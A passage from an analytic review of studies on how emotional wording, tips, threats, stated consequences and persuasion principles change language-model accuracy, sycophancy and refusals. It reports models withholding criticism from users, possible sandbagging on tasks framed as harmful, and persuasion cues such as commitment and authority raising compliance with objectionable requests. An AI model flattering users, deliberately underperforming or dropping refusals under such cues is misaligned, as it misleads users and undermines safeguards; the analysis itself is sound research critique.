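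They then ran their own test in June 2024 on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3. They picked 150 questions by hand from each of five reasoning benchmarks, because many benchmark questions contain mistakes. They added one of the emotional texts, chosen at random, to each of the 750 questions, which avoids the selection problem. They left out "Are you sure?" because models tended to answer it and ignore the task. Accuracy rose by 1%, which was not significant (p = 0.74). The largest gain for any model on any benchmark was 8.7%, for the smaller Llama 3 on commonsense questions, which was also not significant.

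This rules out a large general benefit for those models, but not a small one. If a model gets about 80% of 750 questions right, the difference between two such scores, treated as separate samples, has a margin of error of around 4 points either way, which is wider than the average gains in the original data. Vaugrante and colleagues also found no benefit from asking models to think step by step, and suggested that newer models do this without being asked. Emotional texts could likewise have once prompted more careful answers that later models give anyway, so the null result doesn't settle whether the texts helped in 2023. Their criticism that the original study used only 45 tasks is misplaced, because most of those tasks contain up to 100 questions each.

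### Emotion before the question and inside it

Two studies from April 2026 looked at users who sound emotional but aren't trying to motivate the chatbot, which is probably the more common case. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) put a short first-person sentence before each question, such as "I'm seriously freaking out about this decision!" It tested six emotions on Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2, using six benchmarks that covered arithmetic, medicine, reading comprehension, common sense, social situations and a mix of hard reasoning tasks.

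Most changes in accuracy were close to zero. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, none of the six emotions moved any of these three models by more than half a point. GPT-OSS, which Zhao and colleagues added for this benchmark, lost up to 1.8 points. Moving the sentence to the middle or end of the problem made little difference. On medical questions, stronger wording such as "I am extremely afraid" had nearly the same effect as "I am afraid". GPT-4o had written the sentences for the main test, so Zhao and colleagues also asked four graduate students to write their own for 250 medical questions. The results on Qwen3-14B were about the same.

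Accuracy fell much more when they rephrased the math problem itself emotionally, by 1.3 to 7.8 points depending on the model and emotion. They attribute this drop to the rephrasing. Dokme, Reichman and Heck (2026) studied this case with better controls in *TEMPER* and attribute the drop to the emotion. They trained a model to rewrite 900 math and science problems in six emotional styles while keeping every quantity the same, then tested eighteen models. On GSM8K problems, accuracy fell from 78.6% to 73.5% for twelve open models, and from 96.5% to 94.2% for six larger ones, including GPT-5.4 and o3.

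In one problem from Dokme and colleagues, Elvis drives west for 5 hours and east for 8 hours at 18 mph, and the model must say how far he is from home. The disgusted version calls the hours "revolting" and his speed "pathetic". Qwen-2.5-3B, a small model, correctly answered 54 miles to the original but gave the total distance driven, 234 miles, for the disgusted version. Calm paraphrases of similar length, archaic rewrites and bureaucratic rewrites did not consistently lower scores across the eighteen models. A rewrite with gross details but no emotion words lowered scores by about 3.5 points. The researchers conclude that vivid content competes with the numbers for the model's attention, which explains the result without assuming that the model is upset.

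The evidence that emotional tone itself lowers accuracy is weaker for the larger models. When Dokme and colleagues rewrote the emotional GSM8K problems in a neutral tone, the open models regained 3.9 of the 5.1 points they had lost, but the larger models regained only 0.8 of 2.3. GPT-5.4 scored 97.0% on the originals and 95.8% on both the emotional and neutralized versions, so at least for that model, the loss seems to come from the rewriting rather than the emotional tone. The researchers also chose, from several rewrites that preserved the meaning, the one that differed most from the original. This makes an effect easier to find but overstates the effect of an ordinary annoyed message.

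The two studies also differ on which emotion hurts performance most. Surprise was the worst for all four models in Zhao and colleagues' rephrased problems, but one of the mildest in *TEMPER*, where disgust was the worst. If the emotion itself mattered most, I would expect the rankings to be similar. I think placement matters more, since a feeling expressed next to a math problem has almost no effect, while the same feeling spread through the problem can lower scores by a few points. Spreading it through the problem also changes the text that the model has to solve, so it is no longer a pure social-influence cue.

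### Why social questions may react more

Zhao and colleagues found that effects varied most on SocialIQA, a benchmark about everyday social situations. The same emotion could help one model and hurt another, and no emotion was reliably best. They suggest that emotional context interacts with questions that already require reasoning about intentions and beliefs.

An emotional appeal could affect answers about feelings more than answers to math problems. If a math problem about apples starts with "I feel like crying over this mess," the sentence has no bearing on the number of apples, and each step of the calculation strongly favors one next token. But the same sentence could also precede a question about how Jordan will feel after a friend cancels dinner, with "disappointed" and "relieved" among the options. The model then has to infer a feeling from a context that mentions crying. In its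 training text, sad openings tend to come before sad events, so the sentence could make "disappointed" more likely even though it describes the user and not Jordan. Models have emotional information they could misapply in this way, since even a base version of Google's Gemma has internal patterns for emotions, according to *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026).

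This account would also explain why no single emotion works best. A sad sentence would help when the right answer is sad and hurt when it isn't, so the effects would largely cancel out on average. One could test this by checking whether wrong answers shift toward the emotion in the prompt, which accuracy scores don't measure.

A more mundane explanation is that social questions have more near ties between answers. Models get about 95% of GSM8K right, so few of its questions are close enough for a small nudge to change the answer. A social question may also have two reasonable answers, only one of which the answer key accepts. If this explanation is right, an equally long sentence about the weather would cause a similar spread. Difficulty can't fully explain the difference if answers to medical exam questions, which aren't easy, stayed as stable as answers to arithmetic questions. But nobody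 has compared social and non-social questions on which the model was equally close to choosing another answer, so I don't think the data can separate these explanations yet.

### Choosing an emotion for each question

An average effect near zero can include gains on some questions and losses on others. EmotionRL, a method from the same study by Zhao and colleagues, is meant to use these differences by choosing an emotion for each question. The researchers first ran every training question with each of the six emotional sentences and recorded which ones led to a right answer. Without changing the language model itself, they then trained a small network to predict which emotion to add, based on a numerical summary of the question's meaning.

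For each training question, the network learns toward a set of weights, one per emotion. With the settings that the researchers used, the formula reduces to

wₖ = exp(rₖ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ)

where rₖ is 1 if emotion k led to a right answer and 0 if it didn't. If only fear worked, fear gets a weight of 0.35 and the other five get 0.13 each. If all six worked, or none did, every weight is one sixth and the question gives no reason to prefer any emotion. The network therefore learns only from questions on which the emotions disagree, and the near-zero averages suggest there may not be many of those.

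EmotionRL matched or modestly beat the average of the six fixed emotions on all five benchmarks. The researchers trained it on one set of questions and tested it on another, which avoids the best-of-eleven problem. The results support their conclusion that emotional framing has a weak effect that depends on the input.

It is less clear that the signal depends on emotion. The average of six fixed emotions is a weak baseline because it includes the harmful ones. The single emotion that did best in training would be a stronger baseline. A better test would train the same network to choose among six neutral sentences, such as remarks about the weather or the time of day. If that worked equally well, EmotionRL would be a way of exploiting prompt sensitivity. The network also cannot choose to add nothing, which would presumably be the sensible choice for most questions.

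### More agreeable answers

Emotional wording may affect a model's accuracy less than its willingness to criticize the user. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (Patel, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested joy, encouragement, anger and insecurity on GPT-4o mini. The researchers wrote 17 prompts of different intensities and had the model generate 415 more. Accuracy barely changed. The largest gain was from 91% to 93%, with human-written encouragement, and scores without emotional text varied between 89% and 93% across comparisons.

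They also reported more sycophancy under positive emotions. To measure it, they showed GPT-4o mini two of its own replies to an argument, a math solution or a poem, one written with the emotional text and one without, and asked which was more positive. A score of 0.5 means no difference:

| Emotional text | Arguments | Math | Poems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy, model-written | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Joy, human-written | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
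| Encouragement, model-written | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Encouragement, human-written | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Insecurity, model-written | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Insecurity, human-written | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.43 |

The pattern is consistent for text the model wrote itself, but human-written joy and encouragement raised the sycophancy score in only three of six cases. Patel and colleagues ran no significance tests and used the same model as author, subject and judge, which they acknowledge as a limitation. A more basic problem is that a positive reply isn't necessarily sycophantic, since a cheerful message may simply get a cheerful answer. Their accuracy test is arguably a better measure of sycophancy because its questions can include a wrong guess from the user, such as that baking soda contains nitrogen. A sycophantic model would accept the guess and lose points, but joy and encouragement slightly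 raised accuracy.

*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, August 2026), a larger study, found the strongest effect for negative emotions. It used 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, first judged each post as a story about somebody else, then replied to it as a message from the user. When replying to the user, they withheld between 28% (Claude) and 46% (Llama 3.3) of their critical judgments. This may be partly because the first prompt asked for an evaluation and the second didn't.

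The researchers then added a note about the user's recent mood to the second prompt. The share of withheld criticism rose by an average of 12.9 percentage points if the user had been lonely, 10.3 if distressed and 7.8 if joyful. Claude's share changed little with such a note, but rose by 16 points when users themselves said they were distressed. On a second set of 400 posts with unpopular opinions, negative moods mostly led models to avoid taking a position, and rarely to endorse an opinion they had rejected.

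Even joy had an effect, so some of the increase may come from including any personal information about the user. A neutral detail, such as the user having recently taken up gardening, would have been a useful control. The 5-point difference between loneliness and joy is a more cautious estimate of what a negative mood adds. Fine-tuning may strengthen such effects. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned for warmth made 6.8 percentage points more errors than the originals on plain factual questions, and 12.1 points more when the user expressed both an emotion and a false belief. Most of that increase came from the false belief, since the gap was 11 points with the false belief alone.

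## Whether tips, threats and stated consequences change effort

Tips and threats tell a chatbot that something good will happen if its answer is right, or something bad if it is wrong. Users recommend both, although the consequence is nearly always fictional because a chatbot can't receive money or be physically hurt.

The advice about tips goes back to a programmer who posts as thebes. She joked online about tipping ChatGPT, then tried it and published the results on December 1, 2023. Search Engine Journal reported that replies were 2% shorter than the baseline when she said there would be no tip, 6% longer when she offered $20, and 11% longer when she offered $200. Windows Central's *ChatGPT will provide more detailed and accurate responses* claimed that accuracy improved too, but thebes had measured only length, averaged over five replies. If the lengths of single replies typically differ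 from the average by 20%, two averages of five replies will typically differ by about 13% by chance.

The best-known claim about threats comes from Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who said on stage in Miami in May 2025 that "all models tend to do better if you threaten them", for example with physical violence, according to a transcript from The Singju Post (2025). He added that people don't talk about this much because they feel weird about it. Brin gave no figures and named no model. He introduced his example, a threat to kidnap the model, with the word "historically", so he may have had older models in mind.

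### Tips from $1 to $1,000

Salinas and Morstatter (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, tested tips on GPT-3.5 and three sizes of Llama 2. The models labeled 11,000 items from eleven tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence is grammatical or a tweet sarcastic. These are the shares they got right:

| Sentence added to the prompt | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5 |
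|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 57.7% | 65.0% | 78.6% |
| "I won't tip by the way." | 35.3% | 55.2% | 63.1% | 78.0% |
| A $1 tip "for a perfect response!" | 52.0% | 57.9% | 62.1% | 78.2% |
| The same with $10 | 52.6% | 56.1% | 61.0% | 78.3% |
| The same with $100 | 50.6% | 54.0% | 59.0% | 78.2% |
| The same with $1,000 | 47.8% | 52.0% | 56.9% | 78.1% |

The smallest model gained about ten points from a $1 tip. But it also gained almost eight when Salinas and Morstatter just rephrased the question as a command, and the tip sentence includes a request for a perfect response, while the refusal to tip does not. The fairest comparison is between the four tips, because they differ only in the amount. All three Llama models did 4 to 6 points worse with $1,000 than with $1. A larger incentive should have the opposite effect, and the difference is too large to be luck with this many items.

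GPT-3.5's accuracy hardly changed, although many of its individual answers did. Even adding a single space at the start or end of the prompt changed more than 500 answers. Salinas and Morstatter also compared which items the model got right under each wording, and found that "I won't tip" produced a pattern similar to those produced by offering a tip. GPT-3.5 seems to have reacted more to the mention of tipping than to the prospect of money.

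### Puppies, punches and a trillion dollars

In August 2025 the Wharton group tested both kinds of advice on harder questions. *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) compared a plain prompt with eight others. Three were threats to kick a puppy, punch the model or report it to HR, and two were offers of $1,000 or a trillion dollars. Another used EmotionPrompt's line about the user's career, and another was an email warning that the model would be shut down and replaced unless it got every trial right. The last was a long story in which the model needs money for its mother's cancer treatment, its predecessor was killed for careless work, and Wharton will pay a billion dollars for a good job.

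The models were Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and o4-mini, a reasoning model, which writes intermediate steps before its answer. They answered the 198 GPQA Diamond questions and 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. Each model answered each question 25 times per prompt.

On average, neither money nor threats made a meaningful difference. Meincke and colleagues compared eight prompts with a plain one in five models, which gives 40 comparisons per benchmark. About two of the 40 should be significant by chance, and they found five on GPQA and ten on MMLU-Pro. Their published summary reports no correction for the number of comparisons. A simple correction would require a p-value below 0.00125. Their example from GPQA, a 4-point difference for the career line in Gemini 2.0 Flash, would miss that threshold with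 a p-value of 0.002.

Nine of the fifteen significant differences came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, and none from GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini. All eight comparisons for a model on one benchmark use the same plain-prompt score, so an unusually high or low score could make several of them significant together. The fifteen differences are therefore weaker evidence than fifteen independent results would be.

Two of the larger effects have little to do with incentives. The shutdown email lowered both Gemini models' scores on MMLU-Pro because they discussed the email instead of answering the question. The cancer story raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on MMLU-Pro by almost 10 points, but it also tells the model it is an expert and should complete the task fully. Nobody has tested those instructions without the rest of the story.

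Other evidence on threats is just as mixed. In the Penn State tests of tone from May 2026, threatening prompts were the best of seven tones for one model and the worst for two others. A small informal experiment with 100 questions from each of three benchmarks suggests that distraction may be part of the problem. Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, did worse after a threat if it wrote out its reasoning first, but not if it had to answer at once. Such distractions mostly did not affect the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A model that writes out its reasoning can start discussing the threat, as the Gemini models did with the email.

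### Swings on single questions

Although the averages barely moved, Meincke and colleagues reported large changes on individual questions. On GPQA, prompts raised the success rate on some questions by up to 36 percentage points and lowered it on others by up to 28. On MMLU-Pro, the largest gain was 28 points and the largest drop was 35. The researchers concluded that nobody can predict whether a prompt will help or hurt on a given question.

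Luck could produce swings of this size. Suppose that the prompt makes no difference and the model has the same probability p of answering a question correctly under both wordings. With n runs per wording, the difference between the two success rates has a standard deviation of

SD = √(2p(1 − p) / n)

For p = 0.5 and n = 25, the difference between two measured success rates has a standard deviation of 14.1 points. The largest of 198 independent, normally distributed errors is on average about 2.74 standard deviations above zero. If every GPQA question had a 50% success rate, the largest improvement and the largest decline from chance alone would therefore each be about 39 points. With 100 questions, each would be about 35 points.

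Most questions aren't that evenly balanced, and the expected swing shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1. If the success rate on every question were 90% (or 10%), the largest improvement among 198 would be about 24 points. A question that a model always gets right or always gets wrong doesn't swing at all. If 40 of the 198 questions were at 50% and the rest were fixed, the expected maximum would be about 30 points.

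These figures are for one model and one pair of prompts, but eight prompts and five models give 7,920 comparisons on GPQA. If the true accuracy were 50% in all of them, chance alone would push the largest difference above 50 points. The observed 36-point difference therefore doesn't show that any threat or tip affected any particular question, and if such differences are due to chance, they can't be predicted.

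The group's first prompting report is better evidence that wording can matter on single questions. Its swings between "Please" and "I order you" exceeded 60 points with 100 runs per wording, while chance alone would produce swings of at most about 19 points. The later swings may have been smaller because the reports used different randomness settings. With randomness at zero, as in the first report, raising the probability of a correct answer from 49% to 51% could turn consistent failure into consistent success. In the later report, the model drew answers according to their probabilities, so the same change would raise the success rate by only two points. Researchers could test whether a particular tip helps on a particular question by rerunning the questions with the largest swings, because swings due to chance would mostly disappear.

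### Paying models like participants in an experiment

Economists who study motivation often pay people to do tedious tasks, such as counting the zeros in a table, and vary the pay. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) gave eight of these tasks to 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models ranged from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, so the test is much more current than Wharton's. Every model did the tasks both with ordinary instructions and with instructions that called it a human participant in an academic experiment, in case money affects a model only when it plays a character who could spend it.

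| Instructions | "No monetary compensation" | $0.50 for each correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.1% | 68.6% |
| "You are a human participant" | 68.6% | 68.6% |

With a neutral prompt that mentioned neither money nor humans, average accuracy was 68.5%. Each accuracy figure is based on 3,680 answers, 20 per model and task. The software generated a task for each run, so these repetitions are closer to new questions than ten runs of the same 50-question test are. Even by a cautious calculation, the margin of error for the difference between two conditions is about 2 points. Some p-values in the paper's tables must be mistakes because they are greater than 1, but the accuracy figures support the conclusion without them.

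Four tasks left little room for improvement. The models added three numbers correctly every time and completed number sequences 90% of the time. But they solved 25% of the small Sudokus and counted the zeros correctly in 27% of the tables, and money didn't help with those either. For individual models and tasks, most differences were at most two correct answers out of 20, in either direction.

Belotti and colleagues explain the result by arguing that a model has "no effort margin" because each query triggers a fixed computation, so it always works as hard as it can. This is roughly true of a single token, but the computation for a whole reply is about proportional to its number of tokens, which the prompt can change a great deal. A model therefore has something like an effort margin, at least when it reasons in writing. In the Penn State physics example, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more than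 twenty times as many tokens after one prompt as after another.

The experiment also limited how much the models could vary their effort. Belotti and colleagues set models with adjustable reasoning to high effort, capped every reply at 2,048 tokens and counted anything longer as wrong. If a bonus had made a model think for 5,000 tokens, its answer would have been counted as wrong. The study therefore shows that promising 50 cents doesn't improve accuracy within a fixed token limit, but leaves open whether a prompt can change how much work a model does.

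### How an unpayable tip could lengthen an answer

A tip could make replies longer without making them more accurate, because a reply's length depends on many token choices, while a multiple-choice answer may depend on only one. Suppose a model has a 0.5% chance of ending its reply after each token, so its replies average 1/0.005 = 200 tokens. If mentioning a tip lowers that chance by a tenth, to 0.45%, the average rises to 222 tokens, an 11% increase. If the same model has a 98% chance of picking the right option (odds of 49 to 1), changing those odds by a tenth would move the probability only to 97.8% or 98.2%.

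An offer of a tip could change a model's effort without the model expecting payment. Asking for a "perfect solution" is itself a request for thorough work. The model may also have learned from human writing that offers of payment tend to come before longer, more careful replies, such as a detailed proposal after a job posting.

Extra length can improve an answer if the model uses it to work through a calculation, but it can also be padding. In the July 2026 Penn State test, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite wrote far more after the polite prompt than after the neutral one but was no more accurate. Word counts therefore can't show that tips produce better answers. A study that only counts correct options, however, could miss a change in style that users would notice.

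### Stated motivation

Promises of money change what models report about their own motivation. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two small open models to rate how motivated they were to do various tasks, on a scale from 0 to 100. The ratings were fairly stable when the researchers repeated the question. They rose after statements such as a promise of $1,000 and fell sharply after a statement that the task was futile. When choosing between two tasks, the models were also more likely to pick the one that came with a reward or a punishment.

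Once a model had started on a task, the promises no longer had a consistent effect, improving the work for only some combinations of model and sentence. The discouraging sentences reliably reduced length, effort and overall quality, as rated by a language model. But the futility sentence included the words "no point in trying hard". A model that follows instructions would do less after reading this, even if nothing in it resembles discouragement.

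Nahum and colleagues also found that models did better on tasks for which they reported more motivation, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.41 between ratings and judged performance. They compare this with similar correlations in people. Much of the correlation in models could come from differences between the tasks. For example, one task was to count from one to a billion. A model can't complete it, and it resembles work that people describe as dull, so a model would report low motivation and perform poorly even if neither affected the other.

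### Preferred outcomes as incentives

Perhaps money fails because models have no use for it, and something they do prefer would work better. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this in June 2026 on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. They first had each model choose repeatedly between two outcomes, such as saving 60 giant pandas or one human, or adopting one of two policies. They then fitted a standard model of choice, due to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, which in its usual form is

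P(i over j) = Φ((uᵢ − uⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²))

Here uᵢ is the average value of outcome i to the model, σᵢ is how much that value varies from one choice to the next, and Φ turns the result into a probability. The fitted values predicted 94% of the choices the researchers had held back from the fitting. The preferences were therefore consistent, though some were odd. For example, DeepSeek V3.2 ranked saving 60 giraffes above saving one human.

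Next, the models wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three smaller models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI judged the two texts without seeing the promise.

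The same setup also tested other additions to the prompt:

| Comparison | First version's share of wins, ties excluded | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model prefers vs. one it ranks low | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Outcome the model prefers vs. funding for a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
| Appeal to make an effort vs. no appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer vs. "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
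| Harmful outcome vs. no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Models did not write detectably better essays when an outcome they preferred was at stake. The judges declared a winner in fewer than half of the 8,400 pairs, and the essay written for the preferred outcome won barely more than half of those. Its win rate did not reliably rise when the model ranked the two outcomes further apart or could reason before writing. Models wrote no better essays to save 1,000 lives than they did for a competition with nothing at stake.

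The appeal to make an effort shows that the models could do better and that the judges could detect the improvement. But it was a direct request for better work, so it is more a task instruction than an incentive. Part of its effect came from length, since essays grew by about 17 words and incident reports by about 66, and the judges tended to favor longer texts. The effect was weakest for translation, where the source text limits how much a model can add. Essays still gained depth of argument after an adjustment for length, so the improvement wasn't only padding.

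The change from "skilled" to "world-class" is a closer match, since it alters only one description. It fits the idea that a model plays a character, because a world-class essayist should write better essays than a skilled one. The effect was largest for essays, at 74.4%, and unclear for incident reports and translations.

These wins don't measure correctness. Zhou and Ackerman also tested whether preferred outcomes improved results on tasks with right answers, and found no reliable benefit. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, models solved 57.7% with a preferred outcome at stake, 59.5% with a low-ranked one and 57.3% with no outcome at stake.

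One objection is that the models may have treated the sponsor as fictional. A person who loves pandas wouldn't write a better essay for a promise they thought was made up. The experiment can't tell whether the models' preferences don't motivate them or the models just didn't believe the promise. The models did respond to the harmful outcomes, which is some evidence against this objection, but they may have reacted to the harmful words without treating the promise as real.

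Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the preferences found in such choices aren't desires like those that motivate animals, and that odd preferences are therefore not necessarily a safety concern. The second conclusion goes further than the experiment supports, because a preference can affect behavior without affecting effort. They cite work by Slama and colleagues from earlier in 2026, in which models' preferences matched their advice about donations and their refusal patterns, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

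Models' stated preferences also differ from their choices outside writing tasks. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (October 2026) compares models' answers to direct questions about preferences with their choices in strategic games. Every model valued environmental outcomes highly when asked directly, but substantially less when playing. The models also gave more weight to a partner's payoff in their direct answers than in the games.

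### Harmful consequences

The model's writing got worse when the prompt said that winning the competition would fund something harmful, the only stated consequence that reliably changed quality. Judges preferred this text in only 40.5% of decided comparisons with text written under a prompt that mentioned no sponsor. Grant summaries did worst, winning 29.9%, and translations also fell clearly below half. For essays and incident reports, the intervals included 50%.

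Zhou and Ackerman write that this looks like sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. A simpler explanation is that the model partly refused. Training a model to refuse harmful prompts could also make its replies shorter and less committed when it does answer them. The texts were 15 to 25 words shorter in the three tasks other than translation. Grant summaries also scored lower on the rigor of their evaluation plans and on managing risk, after an adjustment for length. Either explanation could be true without the model wanting to prevent the harm, and readers can't tell from the finished texts whether it held back on purpose.

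Unlike a tip, which only adds pressure to try harder, the harmful sentence gives the model a reason to help less, because it states that good work will help somebody do damage. The researchers removed outright refusals before the judging, so the remaining texts were all complete and usable. A user who received one of the weaker grant summaries would have had no refusal to warn them.

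## How seven persuasion principles change refusals

Promises of money, threats and preferred outcomes did little to improve models' work, but refusals may be easier to change. Whether a model helps often depends on the first few words of its reply, so a social-influence cue could turn a refusal into an answer without making the model better at the task.

The Wharton group tested the effect of persuasion on refusals in two studies. In the preliminary study (Meincke et al., July 2025), persuasion raised GPT-4o mini's compliance with objectionable requests from 33.3% to 72.0%. In the larger study (Meincke et al., PNAS, May 2026), it raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3% in three reasoning models, GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. These figures compare persuasive prompts with matched control prompts, so they don't show that persuasion works better than simply asking. In the 2026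 study, four of the seven principles worked worse than simply asking.

### GPT-4o mini in 2025

In both experiments the researchers paired every principle with every request. This factorial design shows whether a cue that works on one request also works on another. Each figure in this table comes from 1,000 conversations:

| Principle | Insult, control | Insult, with cue | Anesthetic, control | Anesthetic, with cue |
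|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 31.9% | 72.4% | 4.7% | 95.2% |
| Commitment | 18.8% | 100.0% | 0.7% | 100.0% |
| Liking | 28.3% | 49.6% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Reciprocity | 12.2% | 22.5% | 85.4% | 92.3% |
| Scarcity | 13.2% | 85.1% | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| Social proof | 90.4% | 95.8% | 1.0% | 17.5% |
| Unity | 2.1% | 46.5% | 29.6% | 54.2% |
| Average | 28.1% | 67.4% | 38.5% | 76.5% |

The average effect was about the same for both requests, at 39 and 38 percentage points, but the effects of individual principles differed widely between them. Authority added 41 points for the insult and 91 for the anesthetic, while scarcity added 72 and 29. Only commitment had a very large effect on both. GPT-4o mini called the user a jerk every time the conversation already contained "You're a bozo!"

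A language model scored whether each reply complied, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. The scoring model saw only the reply, so the cue could not directly affect its scoring. Insults are usually easy to score, but some replies fall in between. In one unity control conversation, GPT-4o mini wrote that it could call the user a jerk if that would help them process their feelings, and then told them to be kind to themselves.

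Meincke and colleagues then ran the same experiment with three more insults ("idiot", "imbecile" and "dunce") and two more drugs, for another 70,000 conversations. The persuasion prompts raised compliance from 22% to 51%, an effect of 28 points, compared with 39 in the first experiment. Some shrinkage would be expected if the original prompts suited the original requests unusually well. The researchers report that they had calibrated the prompts for each principle to avoid compliance rates near 0% or 100%, so the wording was already somewhat adjusted before the main run.

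### Three reasoning models in 2026

In the second study, the researchers dropped the insult request and tested only requests about regulated substances. To avoid picking the substances by hand, they grouped the entries on the US government's lists of controlled drugs and chemicals by pharmacological category, then took one borderline substance from each of six categories. Each rate below pools 9,000 conversations across the three models and six substances. The last column, explained below, compares each prompt with the request on its own.

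| Principle | Control | With cue | Effect of the cue | Prompt with cue compared with the bare request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 25% | 35% | +10 | −12 |
| Commitment | 47% | 83% | +36 | +36 |
| Liking | 19% | 26% | +7 | −21 |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% | +7 | −16 |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% | +9 | +16 |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% | +19 | +29 |
| Unity | 23% | 45% | +22 | −2 |

All seven effects are statistically significant, as are 19 of the 21 effects for single models. Commitment accounts for a large part of the average, and the other six principles average 12 points. Some single results are much larger. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that a unity cue raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance from 6% to 66% for one substance. That rise is nearly three times the pooled effect of unity, and the most striking of the 126 combinations of model, substance and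 principle will always be unrepresentative.

"Compliance" in these figures seems to include partial replies. Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, an article for the psychology news site PsyPost, writes that the models complied "in some capacity" in 35.3% of control conversations. A cue that only turned refusals into vague outlines would therefore count as fully effective. The published averages don't show how often a cue produced a detailed answer that the model would not otherwise have given.

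The scoring adds some uncertainty too. According to Dolan, human raters checked 70 of the 126,000 conversations. With a sample that small, the reported correlation of 0.73 between the human and machine ratings could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8. But errors by the scoring model would probably make the effect look smaller, not larger. Suppose that it correctly recognizes a share s of the compliant replies and a share c of the refusals, with or without a cue. Then

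observed difference = (s + c − 1) × true difference

If both shares are 90%, a true effect of 20 points is measured as 16. Scoring errors could create an effect where none exists only if they were more common for one kind of prompt, for example if cues produced friendlier refusals that the scoring model misclassified as help. Ruling that out would take separate error rates for replies to prompts with and without a cue, rather than a correlation over all the replies together.

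### Persuasion compared with simply asking

Six of the seven control prompts placed the request in surrounding text that they shared with the matching persuasive prompt. Only the commitment control simply asked for the prohibited action, although Dolan describes the control prompts in general that way. The 16-point average therefore doesn't measure the advantage of persuading over simply asking.

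In 2026, models complied with the bare request 47% of the time, more often than with the persuasive prompts for authority, liking, reciprocity and unity. When the user praised them first, they complied 26% of the time. The praise helped, since compliance was 19% for the control prompt, which had the surrounding text without the praise. That control was 28 points below the bare request. The six persuasive prompts other than commitment averaged 46%, one point below the bare request.

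The matched control isolates the cue, so it is the right baseline for testing whether models respond to social influence. Most of these prompts did nothing or backfired when compared with the bare request, which is the right baseline for judging how much a persuasive prompt helps someone who wants a model to drop its refusal. This may be because fine-tuning has taught newer models to be wary of a sensitive request that comes with a story, although neither study tested this.

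GPT-4o mini, by contrast, called the user a jerk in 18.8% of conversations with the bare request and more often with every persuasive prompt. But much of the increase still came from the text surrounding the persuasive cue. The model complied in 90.4% of conversations with the social proof control, in which the user says that only 8% of language models agreed to insult them. Something else in that prompt, such as the statement that the request was part of a study, probably explains why compliance was so much higher than with the bare request.

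In the unity pair, the control seems to have lowered compliance. It opens with the user saying that few people understand how they think and feel, and GPT-4o mini then gave the insult only 2.1% of the time. The persuasive version keeps this opening but adds that the model does understand them and feels like family, and the model gave the insult 46.5% of the time. That rate is 44 points higher than with the control but only 28 points higher than with the bare request. Part of the measured effect may come from making a sad message more positive rather than from a sense of shared identity.

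### Cues as evidence about the user

GPT-4o mini's replies suggest that cues, like the famous chemist's name in the 2026 authority pair, can work partly by giving the model information. In Meincke and colleagues' example of the bare request, the model answered that the user might be "feeling down" on themselves and offered to listen. After the unity cue, it said the user seemed to want "a bit of playful honesty". After the reciprocity cue, it said they seemed to be looking for a playful interaction.

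Someone who asks a model to "call me a jerk" could be joking or miserable, and the insult is harmless only if they are joking. A cue that makes joking more likely is a good reason to comply, even for a model with no tendency to favor friends or return favors. Asking to be called a "bozo" first is strong evidence of joking, because a person who asks for two silly insults in a row is probably playing.

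A person asking about a regulated substance may or may not have a legitimate purpose. Expertise, a relationship with the person asking, and the claim that a question is common all make a legitimate purpose more plausible. Praise for the model (liking), a favor (reciprocity) and a deadline (scarcity) give little evidence of the purpose. In 2026 these last three cues had the smallest effects, averaging 8 points, while the other four averaged 22.

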